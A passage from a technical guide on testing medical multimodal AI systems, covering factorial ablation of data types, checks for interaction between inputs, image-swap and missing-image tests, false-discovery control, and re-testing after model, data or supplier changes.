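To find a capability that depends on several data types, the testing team runs the same patients' data through the system repeatedly, each time including a different combination of types. This method is called factorial ablation. The hypothetical drafting system receives X-rays, laboratory results and clinical notes, so the team runs seven combinations: each type alone, each of the three pairs, and all three together.

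### Running the same patients through every subset

Every run must use the same patients. If the X-ray run covered everyone and the laboratory run covered only patients who had blood tests, a difference between the scores could come from the patients rather than the data types. The question, the model version and the number of repeats should also stay the same. The team should save each patient's score from each run for later use.

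The inputs should also date from about the same time, which can rule out most of the available records. Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Loud or Silent?*, matched heart ultrasound studies with ECGs. Of the 6,324 labelled ultrasound studies from patients who also had an ECG on file, only 1,678 had an ECG recorded within 24 hours of the ultrasound. Requiring a hospital admission as well left 1,208 studies from 1,003 patients. A wider window would keep more patients, but an ECG from a month earlier may predate the illness.

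Evaluators can remove an input by masking it in the finished model or by training a new model without it. Bui and colleagues masked it, because they wanted to know what a hospital's existing system does when an ultrasound is missing. They argue that training a new model on the remaining input would instead show how good a model built for that input can be. An overseer needs both results, because masking alone can mislead. A system trained on few patients without X-rays may do badly when the X-ray is masked for that reason alone. The notes would then look less informative than they are, and the benefit of combining them with X-rays would look larger. If a new classifier trained only on the notes predicts death almost as well as the full system, the notes already contained most of the predictive information.

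As a shortcut, many studies remove one input at a time from the full set. *MedM2T* (2025) did this with a model that predicts heart and vascular disease. Removing laboratory data reduced performance the most on average, while removing the ECG reduced it the most for heart failure. This method shows which inputs a model depends on for each target, but not whether an input added a separate signal or interacted with the others. If the notes quote the laboratory results, removing either one may also change performance very little.

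### What adding the signals would give

In the simplest version of the mortality example, the X-ray alone gave no information about death within a year. Suppose, more realistically, that the system reaches an AUC of 0.62 from the X-ray, 0.66 from the laboratory results and notes, and 0.81 from all the data combined. The laboratory results and notes count as one input here because the hospital connected them together.

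The joint result beats the best single input by 0.15. But two unrelated signals would produce some gain even if the system did nothing more than add them up, so the team should first work out how large that gain would be. Assume that each score follows a normal distribution, with the same variance among patients who die and patients who survive, and that the two scores are independent within each of those groups. Each AUC then corresponds to a number z, where

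AUC = Φ(z)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the best weighted sum of two scores, the squares add:

z² = z₁² + z₂²

An AUC of 0.62 gives z₁ = 0.305, and an AUC of 0.66 gives z₂ = 0.412. Their squares sum to 0.263, so z = √0.263 = 0.513 and the expected AUC is Φ(0.513), or about 0.70. The system's actual AUC is 0.81, and the excess of 0.11 is the warning sign.

This is a special case of a formula that Su and Liu published in 1993, which *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* gives for any number of markers. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) adds that if the scores are normally distributed and vary together in the same way in both groups, no other way of combining them can beat the best weighted sum. A true AUC of 0.81 is therefore impossible under the stated assumptions. If the true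 AUC is 0.81, the two scores may be correlated or not normally distributed, the separate runs may have understated what each input contains, or the system may be getting something from the combination that neither input provides. The last of these is the capability the team is looking for.

### Correlated signals and a fitted comparison

Correlation is the easiest of these explanations to check. If the two scores have a correlation of ρ within each outcome group, the formula becomes

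z² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂) / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation within each group | Expected AUC | Excess of the observed 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.66 | 0.81 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

When two scores have a moderate positive correlation, they partly repeat each other, so the second adds less. When the correlation is negative, their errors tend to cancel. In an example from *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, the combined AUC falls from 0.795 to 0.770 as the correlation rises from −0.1 to 0.2. Negative correlations do occur in medical data. *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (2026) examined 1,934 fats and related molecules in blood and found that about 42% of pairwise correlations were negative, although this count does not show how strong they were. But a correlation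 of −0.66 between two risk scores for the same outcome would be surprising, so correlation alone probably does not explain the result in the example.

The team has to measure the correlation separately among patients who died and patients who survived. In the whole group, two scores that both predict death will be correlated for that reason alone.

A fitted model avoids most of these assumptions. The team takes each patient's two separate scores, s₁ and s₂, and fits a logistic regression:

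log-odds of death = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂

The team fits the weights on one group of patients and calculates the AUC on another. The fitted weights automatically account for correlation between the scores, and the team can replace each straight line with a curve if the scores are far from normal. If this model reached an AUC of 0.72, the excess would shrink from 0.11 to 0.09. Adding a term for the product of the two scores would not adequately test for interaction. In the two-finding example, each separate score is the same for every patient, so their product is too, and only the system's own joint output can reveal the capability.

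The same logic applies to a single patient. Suppose 10% of patients die within a year, the X-ray alone raises one patient's estimate to 20%, and the notes alone raise it to 30%. If the X-ray and notes provide independent evidence, their effects add in log-odds, so the two together should give about 49%.

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tested whether four small general models add evidence in this way. They used 2,765 non-medical questions for which a picture and a passage supported different answers, and made each source less reliable by blurring the pictures and replacing words in the passages. They then used the preference each source produced alone to predict the models' preference when both sources were degraded. A weighted sum explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three models and 69% for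 the fourth. Giving both sources a weight of 1 explained only 48% to 72%, so fitting the weights is worthwhile. Adding an interaction term changed these figures by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

This supports addition as the default expectation. But each source in the study suggested a complete answer, so an interaction would have helped the models little. The result doesn't show how they would behave on a question that needs both sources.

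### Scoring every mismatched pair

*Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) introduces a way to separate the additive effects of each data type from the interactions between them in a finished model. The method requires only the model's numerical scores, with no retraining. Applied to the drafting system, it pairs every patient's X-ray with every patient's notes and scores all the pairs, including those that mix two patients. Each patient's new score is the average for their X-ray across all the notes, plus the average for their notes across all the X-rays, minus the average over all pairs. These new scores are the output of the closest purely additive version of the model.

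In the two-finding example, a perfect model gives a score of 1 when exactly one finding is abnormal and 0 otherwise. Any X-ray then averages 0.5 across all the ECGs, and any ECG averages 0.5 across all the X-rays. The additive score is therefore 0.5 for every patient. The capability disappears, as it should, because it depends on combining the X-ray with the ECG.

Hessel and Lee confirmed this on artificial data that required an interaction between inputs, where a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8% in its additive version. On two sets of questions about photographs, designed to require both picture and question, a model lost 30 and 19 percentage points. On seven tasks based on social media posts, however, the additive versions usually performed about as well as the full models, even when a complex model had beaten a simple one. A complex model's higher score is therefore poor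 evidence that it uses interactions between its inputs.

In the mortality example, if the additive version reached 0.71, most of the excess would come from interaction. If it reached 0.81, there would be no sign of interaction, and the single-input runs must have understated what the X-ray or the notes contain. The system predicts death well in both cases, but in the second, a better test of one input could have found the ability.

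The number of runs grows with the square of the number of patients. A thousand patients require a million runs, so Hessel and Lee suggest using repeated samples of about 500. Some pairs will also be implausible, such as a young woman's X-ray with an old man's notes, and the system may respond to the mismatch. Pairing only patients of the same sex and similar age reduces this problem.

### Shuffled, neutral and conflicting inputs

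A test that takes less work gives each patient the X-ray of another patient with the same outcome, death or survival. Each input still carries its own signal about death, but the link between a patient's X-ray and other inputs is broken. If the AUC falls from 0.81 to about 0.70, the excess depended on that link. The fall could still reflect correlation between the inputs, so this test only supplements the fitted comparison.

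Replacing an X-ray with one from a patient with the opposite label, and separately with one from a patient with the same label, tests whether a system's answers follow the finding in the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* used both swaps on eight openly available systems, with 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Four systems changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label, and 18% to 26% when it had the same label, so their answers evidently depended at least in part on the finding. Mistral-Small-4-119B, a large general model, changed about 15% under the opposite-label swap and 14% under the same-label swap, so its answers changed without following the finding. With only one kind of swap, evaluators could have mistaken this instability for use of the image. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question.

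It is hard to replace an input with a neutral one. When the same audit substituted a photograph of a cat for the X-ray, the three language models that normally used the image answered "no" whenever they answered. They had apparently treated the photograph as an X-ray without the finding. A constant "no" affects accuracy more than the AUC, because it is correct for every healthy patient, while the AUC stays at 0.5 if every patient gets the same answer.

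*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses five image conditions: the real image, a blank one, one with its pixels shuffled, no image, and a wrong image that resembles the right one. Using several is sensible because each can fail differently. For example, shuffling the pixels destroys the anatomy but keeps the number of pixels of each shade, and Sutariya and Petersen reported that those numbers alone were enough to identify race. A team testing whether a model can identify race should not assume that a shuffled X-ray contains no racial information.

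Giving a model conflicting inputs shows which one it relies on more. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on whether 1,000 chest X-rays were normal. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time when given each patient's own X-ray and text. When the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 18%. When the researchers swapped the X-ray instead, its answers still matched the original patient's diagnosis 82% of the time. Its accuracy was 83% with the text alone and 67% with the X-ray alone. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

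The models clearly followed the text, but the paper describes that text in one place as clinical history and in another as a report of the radiological findings. If it was the report, it contained the answer, and relying on it was reasonable. A team that runs a conflict test should first remove any sentence in the text that gives the conclusion.

A conflict test also needs a version in which the sources agree. *When Prompts Mislead* (2026) marked the abnormal area on photographs of the retina and added a written diagnosis that either matched or contradicted the mark. Without the matching version, nobody could tell whether the answer changed because the diagnosis contradicted the mark or just because there was a diagnosis.

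Test results can also lead readers to underestimate how much a model uses images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) replaced the images in 40 exam questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, which they call brittle. But most questions of this kind have five options, so a model that ignored the new image would rarely have chosen the new answer. The 52% score is therefore evidence that GPT-5 often used the image.

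### Answers given without the image

The simplest test is to remove the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked leading models 200 questions about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions common in evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When asked to diagnose missing images, Gemini 3 Pro often named urgent conditions, such as a heart attack or melanoma.

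Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard tests, three of them medical, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses, which the calculation does not subtract. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray test. On new questions from the same test, it outperformed every leading multimodal model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Guessing cannot explain that result, so the questions evidently gave away many of the answers.

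Gu and colleagues found that removing images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. They then selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Without the images, GPT-5 still answered 37.7% of these correctly, when guessing would give 20%. Its score fell to 20% when they replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, so the original options had been providing clues.

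These shortcuts can make a team credit the X-ray with an inference that came from the text. They can also make a capability falsely appear to depend on combining the inputs, which is easier to overlook. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without comment. In Gu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o refused so often that it scored 3.4%. Suppose a team tests the drafting system on the notes alone and tells it that no X-ray is available. Its answers become cautious and its AUC drops to 0.66, although the notes could have supported 0.80. When the team restores the X-ray, the AUC rises to 0.81, and the system appears to have a new capability that depends on combining the X-ray with the notes.

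To avoid this, the team can run the notes-only condition three ways: with the X-ray left out and the model not told, with the X-ray left out and the model told it is missing, and with another patient's X-ray in its place. The highest of the three scores is the safest to use in the additive comparison. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) omitted images without telling the models, for the reason Asadi and colleagues identified.

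The system's apparent confidence cannot replace these runs. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian exam questions with a blank placeholder. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) used 60 questions from the same exam to test whether a model gives up an answer more readily when it never had the image. When told that others had agreed on a different answer, the model changed its answer in 94.4% of cases with the real image and 98.1% with the blank. When the challenge expressed only vague doubt, the model changed its answer less often with the blank (51.8%) than with the real image (62.5%). The model had detected the blank image in 35 of the 60 questions before any challenge.

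Another possible remedy is to filter out the compromised questions. Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each test. This also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. With five options, three models guessing independently would eliminate about 49% of questions even if none contained a clue. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below chance, so the filter had probably selected questions that the models found difficult. Asadi and colleagues accept that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

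### Perception and deduction in ECG readings

If an inference does depend on an ECG or an image, the team will want to know what the system detected in it. Many models provide a written explanation. In *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026) check the perception and deduction in such explanations separately. For perception, they check whether the features the explanation mentions are present in the signal, and for deduction, whether those features support the diagnosis according to standard medical references.

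To check perception, a language model splits the explanation into separate claims, such as "the heartbeats are irregularly spaced", then writes and runs code that tests each one against the ECG. The researchers first tried this on cardiologists' notes, and it confirmed 83% of the claims. To check deduction, they remove the diagnosis from the explanation and search a database of diagnostic criteria for the closest match. The explanation scores well if the criteria it matches belong to the patient's true diagnosis.

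Every claim was correct in 67% of the cardiologists' notes, but in only 15% to 16% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations. For the best specialist ECG models, the figure was 25% to 30% on questions about rhythm and waveform. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack but cited deep Q waves that the ECG did not contain. Across models and tasks, accuracy correlated more strongly with deduction (0.70) than with perception (0.18).

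Xu and colleagues conclude that a model can classify well without reading the signal correctly. The difference between the correlations probably overstates this, because the deduction score is close to a second measure of accuracy. A model that picks the right diagnosis and lists its textbook signs will score well on both. A written explanation may also not reflect how the model produced its answer, so false claims about an ECG do not prove that the model didn't use it. The team should check the explanation and then swap in another patient's ECG. If the system still reports the same deep Q waves, its explanation provides no evidence about the input.

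### Testing fewer combinations

Six data types can be tested alone or together in 63 ways. With 1,000 patients, 40 target inferences and five repeats of each question, testing them all would take 12.6 million queries. Probes need less computation because the embeddings from one run can serve all 40 targets.

The most natural way to reduce the number of runs is to test only the six single types, the 15 pairs and the full set. That takes 22 runs per patient, or 4.4 million queries. The pairs will reveal any capability that needs only two types, but will miss one that needs three. The run with all six types is a partial safeguard. If its score is higher than a simple model fitted to the pair scores predicts, the team should start testing the 20 sets of three.

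That safeguard fails if extra data make the system less accurate. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five irrelevant earlier reports to each case. LLaVA 1.5's accuracy fell from 79% to 66%, while GPT-5's fell from 86% to 84%. The added reports always contradicted the current X-ray, so ordinary records would probably reduce accuracy less. Still, a weak system could lose a capability when its inputs increase from three to six.

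Fractional designs test a balanced part of the full set of input combinations. One half design uses the 32 combinations with an even number of inputs, including the empty one, in which the system receives only the question. The usual analysis averages each effect over all the runs, and with this design it cannot separate the interaction of any two inputs from that of the other four, or the interaction of any three from that of the other three. The individual results often resolve the ambiguity. A capability that needs the X-ray, the ECG and the notes should appear in all three of the four-input runs that contain them, and the team can then test just those three together. The half design would miss a capability that appears with exactly three inputs and disappears when a fourth is added.

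A quarter design needs only 16 runs, but it mixes each pair's interaction with that of at least one other pair, so it is suitable only for a first look.

Published studies often test only a few of the possible combinations. *Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs* (2026) predicted death in intensive care. It combined hospital records with X-rays, ECGs or notes in turn, then used all four and reached an AUC of 0.846. These are four of the 11 possible combinations of two or more data types. That is reasonable for a study meant to improve prediction, but the design cannot show whether the X-rays and notes interact, because it never used them together without ECGs.

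### False alarms and confirmation

At the 5% significance level, the full list of 2,280 tests would raise about 114 false alarms if the system had none of the capabilities. If it had 20 of them and the tests detected 16, there would still be about 113 false alarms, so nearly nine out of ten alarms would be false. False alarms also tend to cluster, because the 57 tests for one inference share the same patients and labels. Several related alarms are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

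One solution is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which requires a p-value below 0.00002. That would prevent nearly all false alarms, but it would also hide many real capabilities. A better choice for a search is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results the team flags. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which the chest X-ray audit also used, works as follows for a rate of 10%:

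- sort the 2,280 p-values from smallest to largest
- compare the first with 0.10 × 1/2,280, the second with 0.10 × 2/2,280, and so on
- find the last p-value that is below its limit, and flag it and every smaller one.

The limit is about 0.00004 for the smallest p-value and 0.0009 for the twentieth. If the team flags 20 results, it should expect about two false positives. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. A version of the method that holds for any dependence is about eight times stricter with this many tests.

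Teams should calculate each p-value for the amount by which the joint AUC exceeds the fitted additive model's AUC, not for the joint AUC itself. They often do this by resampling patients, but 1,000 resamples cannot produce a p-value much below 0.001. Smaller p-values require tens of thousands of resamples or a standard formula for the variance of an AUC.

The team should then confirm the flagged results on patients it set aside before the first test. It should finalize the prompts and the additive model's weights before anyone looks at these patients' data. It should report the excess measured in these patients rather than the excess from the first test, because the largest of many noisy results is usually an overestimate.

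How many patients does confirmation take? Suppose the team has 20 results to confirm and wants to limit the chance of any false confirmation to 5%. Each test then has to meet a one-sided level of 0.0025. For an 80% chance of confirming a true excess of δ, the number of deaths required is

deaths = (2.81 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where 2.81 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80%. V is the variance of the difference between the two AUCs, multiplied by the number of deaths. If one patient in ten dies, a standard approximation gives 0.0716 for an AUC of 0.81 and 0.0919 for an AUC of 0.70. Both AUCs come from the same patients, so their errors partly cancel. With an assumed correlation of 0.5 between them,

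V = 0.0716 + 0.0919 − 2 × 0.5 × √(0.0716 × 0.0919) ≈ 0.082

For the excess of 0.11 in the mortality example, the team needs about 91 deaths among 910 patients with complete records. Bui and colleagues' 1,003 patients would barely be enough, with nobody left for the original search. An excess of 0.03 would require about 1,330 deaths among 13,300 patients, and few hospitals could assemble that many without pooling their data.

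## Re-testing when the model, its inputs or its tools change

A test result applies only to the deployed configuration tested, so it may no longer hold after the manufacturer updates the model or the hospital connects new data. Re-benchmarking means repeating a fixed test after release and comparing the result with a baseline recorded at release. The team decides in advance which events count as changes, repeats the tests after each one and compares the results patient by patient.

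### The baseline record

Armoundas and Singh recommend logging the prompts and the context supplied with them, the model version, and the random seeds and settings that govern how the model picks its words. For the hypothetical drafting system, a usable baseline would contain:

- the exact version of the foundation model and of every other component
- the full prompts, including those that users never see
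- the settings, such as image size and the number of repeats
- a field-by-field list of the connected data, with a frozen copy of each test patient's inputs
- every raw output and score, including refusals and scores no better than chance
- the test cases and their labels, stored where nobody can train a model on them.

A product name does not identify a model's version. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, notes that "GPT-4" covered several dated releases, and that accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 releases. Records of failed tests matter as much as records of successful ones, because evaluators can identify a capability as new only if an earlier test showed that the system lacked it.

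If possible, the team should also keep the old version usable so that it can run new tests on both versions. A supplier that hosts its own model may retire the old version, leaving only the saved outputs. Saved probes are of little use on the new model because the numbers in its embeddings usually mean something different, so the team has to train new probes on data from the same patients.

*A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Harada, 2026) gives an example of a baseline for a closed product. Harada put the panel's 190 questions to ChatGPT 5.4, each asking which of two things was harder. The items included marshmallow, steel and ideas such as justice and death. The questions don't test medical ability, but a different pattern of answers later would suggest that the model had changed. ChatGPT gave the same answer in all 64 repeated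 comparisons, but a broader rewrite of the prompt reversed 3 of 36. Harada ran the panel in a single session, so the study does not show that the panel can detect a change over time.

### What counts as a change

An update can greatly extend what a product does without changing its name. *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* describes a Korean chest X-ray product that detected three types of abnormality until February 2021 and nine from March 2021, when the hospital moved to the next version.

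Smaller updates are harder to classify. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a developer that repeated the accuracy tests after changes to the model's architecture but not after corrections to the code. Skipping the tests saves work, but it relies on the developer's judgement that a correction is harmless. Running a few dozen saved cases through both versions would check that judgement with little effort.

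Changes to the components around the model are also a reason to re-test. Many products include a retriever, which searches a collection of documents for text to add to the prompt. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies the queries that get worse results when a developer replaces only the retriever. The hospital can also change what the model receives without changing the product. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* lists new laboratory analysers, reference intervals and reporting formats as examples. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* examines breast ultrasound, where an update to the imaging software can alter the images that a diagnostic model receives.

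The team's written list should therefore cover every part of the deployed configuration and the equipment that produces the data. Someone in the hospital's purchasing and IT departments also has to know about the list, because those departments will hear of most changes first.

### Testing for gains as well as losses

The usual regression test checks whether an update has made a product worse. For cases with known answers, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the standard rule of raising an alarm if performance falls more than a set amount below the baseline. Armoundas and Singh recommend non-inferiority margins, which set the largest acceptable fall, and a return to the old version if performance regresses. A manufacturer can write such tests into a predetermined change control plan. These tests suit the intended use but don't flag improvements, so they can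 miss a new capability, which is an improvement on a task that nobody wanted the product to do.

Suppose the supplier updates the foundation model behind the drafting system, and the team repeats its test of how well the system predicts death within a year. The team forms 400 pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, and uses no patient twice. A version of the system ranks a pair correctly if it gives the patient who died the higher risk. The share of pairs ranked correctly estimates the AUC. An AUC normally compares every patient who died with every survivor, but those comparisons reuse patients, and the statistical test below needs independent pairs.

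| | New version correct | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 260 | 24 | 284 |
| Old version wrong | 64 | 52 | 116 |
| Total | 324 | 76 | 400 |

The AUC has risen from 0.71 to 0.81. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this, using only the pairs on which the versions disagree. If neither version were better, gains and losses should be about equal. The test statistic is

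(gained − lost)² / (gained + lost) = (64 − 24)² / 88 ≈ 18.2

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A value of 18.2 gives a p-value of about 0.00002, so the improvement is almost certainly real.

A one-sided check that allowed a fall of 5 percentage points would have passed this update. The manufacturer would calculate a gain of 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5 to 14.5, and correctly report that the new version was not inferior, but nobody would learn that the product had become much better at predicting death. To catch such changes, the manufacturer should use a two-sided test and set a limit for gains as well as losses. The system could reach an AUC of roughly 0.71 by adding up its separate signals, so the team should also repeat the single-input tests to find out whether the new version has started to combine them.

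In the 24 lost pairs, the old model was right and the new one is wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls this a "negative flip" and measures negative flips as a share of the old model's correct answers, which here is 24 out of 284, or 8.5%. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the overall gain was smaller, so an unchanged average can hide many changed answers.

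A single AUC is not enough to re-test an updated model. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, ran two versions of a tuberculosis detector on X-rays from the same 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. The overall AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.78. Among men aged 55 or over who had previously had tuberculosis, it rose from 0.63 to 0.72, and none of the other seven subgroups showed a significant change. The new version also gave almost everyone a higher score, and the median rose from 0.35 to 0.61. At the old threshold, sensitivity rose from 90.4% to 96.4%, but specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%, and 36% more people would have needed a laboratory test. Raising the threshold for the new version removed nearly all of this difference.

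A re-test should therefore compare subgroups, raw scores and results at the threshold in use. In *Beyond overall accuracy*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) cite this case and argue that hospitals should treat a software update as a change to a clinical intervention. They recommend running the new version in the background first and having a plan to go back to the old one.

Testing with the old prompts may also understate what the new model can do. The team should first use them unchanged, for a fair comparison, and then look for better ones. If a new prompt raises the score, the team should try it on the old version too, since that version may already have had the capability.

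### Silent changes by the supplier

A manufacturer that rents a foundation model over the internet may not know when the supplier changes it. FDA has asked for comment on this problem. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* calls the resulting change in the model's behaviour "service drift".

Repeating even a very short fixed test can reveal changes to a hosted model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to its most likely first tokens, then compared the average log probabilities between adjacent windows of 24 readings. This works because most changes to a model alter its response to almost any input. They flagged 37 suspected changes. When they asked four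 providers about some of the earlier ones, two declined to give details and two did not reply. At GPT-4.1 prices, the method would cost about $0.14 a year per model, compared with $332 for repeating a 100-question test every hour.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for model changes that needs only the output text. Tests that need token probabilities have limited use, since only 23% of the models the researchers could reach through one large gateway returned them. The new method searches for short prompts on which two candidates for the first output token are almost equally likely, so even a slight change to the model shifts the output toward one of them. The researchers monitored 53 hosted models daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the provider had replaced a Mistral model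 with a different, larger one.

Most of the suspected changes in both studies remain unconfirmed, and some may come from new hardware or software rather than a new model. The second study also selected cheap services, so its rate probably does not apply to a supplier under a medical contract. The first study found no changes in 19 models hosted by OpenAI. An alarm shows only that the outputs have shifted, so the team still has to run the capability tests.

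Many suppliers offer dated model versions that they promise not to change. A manufacturer that uses one avoids most surprises from planned updates until the supplier retires that version. The contract can also require the supplier to announce changes some weeks ahead and keep the old and new versions running in the meantime, so that the manufacturer has time to compare them on the same cases. This requirement should cover filters and hidden prompts as well as the model.

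Neither measure helps with accidents. The 2026 study notes that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's responses in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak, so repeated tests are still necessary. A manufacturer that has its own copy of the model can also compare the hosted service with it, using the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025). Another option, which *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests, is to run that copy itself so that nobody else can change it.

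### Run-to-run variation

A language model's answers vary from run to run. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* attributes this variation to the random choice of each word. Removing that randomness does not make the model fully consistent, because other requests the server is handling at the same time can slightly alter the model's calculations.

Simple before-and-after counts are hard to interpret when a model's answers also vary from run to run. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 chose a different answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions several months later. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared answers to 12 clinical scenarios about a year apart. Gemini changed seven, Copilot five and ChatGPT four, and some of the changes were for the worse. To know how many of these changes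 came from updates, one would need to know how many answers change between two runs on the same day.

The team should therefore run the old version twice when it records the baseline. Suppose the two runs disagree on 40 of the 400 pairs, with 20 gained and 20 lost. McNemar's statistic is then 0, as it should be for an unchanged model. The 24 pairs lost in the update look like ordinary variation, but the 64 gained are far too many for that. Averaging five runs of each version would reduce the noise and make smaller gains detectable.

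Results from monitoring tests also vary between runs. The 2025 study describes a permutation test for deciding whether two sets of readings really differ. The test pools the readings from before and after the change, divides them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often the random groups differ by at least as much as the original two. If this almost never happens, variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference.

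### New data with an unchanged model

Connecting laboratory results and notes gave the drafting system a new capability without any change to the model. A tool that lets the model search earlier records can have the same effect, and so can a new field in an existing feed. For example, if the laboratory adds genetic results to a feed that the drafting system already receives, the system has a new data source even though no engineer connected one.

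When a new data type is added, only the combinations that include it need new tests. With six existing types, there are 64 of these: the new type alone, and the new type with each of the 63 possible sets of the others. A shorter list of tests covers the new type alone, with each of the other six, and with all six together. This takes eight runs per patient, but the limits of testing only pairs and the full set apply here too.

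The team should add a ninth run with the original six types, because engineers often rewrite the prompt to make room for new data, and that may change how the model uses the old data. If it has not, the result should match the baseline. If the hospital connects two sources on the same day, as it did with the laboratory results and notes, the team should test them separately as well as together. Otherwise the team will not know which one to disconnect if it finds a problem.

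The hospital can do most of this testing before the connection goes live. It usually has past patients' results on file, so it can supply them to a test copy of the product and compare the outputs with and without them.

### Capabilities that depend on the random start

A model's training starts from random weights, and whether it gains some capabilities depends on those weights. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with ten copies of each size trained from different random weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. Every copy of the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller copies never did. Those that learned it did so suddenly, at different points in training.

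The researchers traced the jump to attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier part of its input. They took the patterns from just after the jump and imposed them on the model from just before it. This recovered most of the capability, so the main obstacle had been learning which parts of the input to draw on.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, had found a similar split. They randomly reset the last layers of two small Qwen2.5 models 80 times each and continued training on the same mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions, copies of the smaller model fell into two groups. One scored near 0% because it had not learned to answer in multiple-choice form, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Copies of the larger model consistently scored around 25% or better. The split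 in the smaller model persisted with a smooth measure of error, so an all-or-nothing metric does not explain it.

This suggests that retraining with the same data and settings could produce a model with different capabilities. A manufacturer should therefore count retraining as a change and test the copy it intends to ship, rather than rely on results from an earlier one. Training the same copy for longer is also a change, since a capability can appear between one saved version and the next.

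The models in these studies differ greatly from those in medical products. The Pythia models had 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only elementary tasks on models with fewer than one billion parameters. Commercial foundation models are usually far larger, and in both studies the larger models were more consistent. Many manufacturers also adapt an existing model, which involves less chance variation than training from the beginning. The effect probably matters most for capabilities that a model can barely learn, which may include some combined-input capabilities.

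### Test cases that leak into training

If test cases enter the training data of a later version, that version may score well because it has memorised the answers. The re-test would then appear to show a new capability that the system does not have with other patients. Memorised answers can also hide a real loss of capability. Test cases can leak when a supplier trains on the prompts it receives, or when the manufacturer retrains on hospital records that include the test patients. Public collections such as MIMIC-CXR are particularly at risk because many developers use them.

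Withholding the labels is not enough, because the supplier might obtain the same patients' later records from another source, and a model trained on those records could learn which patients died. The manufacturer should exclude all of a test patient's records from training, not only the X-ray used in the test. The hospital should also either get the supplier's written promise not to train on test prompts or run the tests on a copy of the model inside its own network.

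Testing the new model on recent patients is a good way to check for leakage. If the AUC for death within a year rises from 0.71 to 0.81 on the old cases, but only from 0.71 to 0.72 on patients X-rayed after the new model's training ended, leakage is the most likely explanation. Labels for this outcome take a year, so for an early warning the team should use other inferences with faster labels, such as insurance type.

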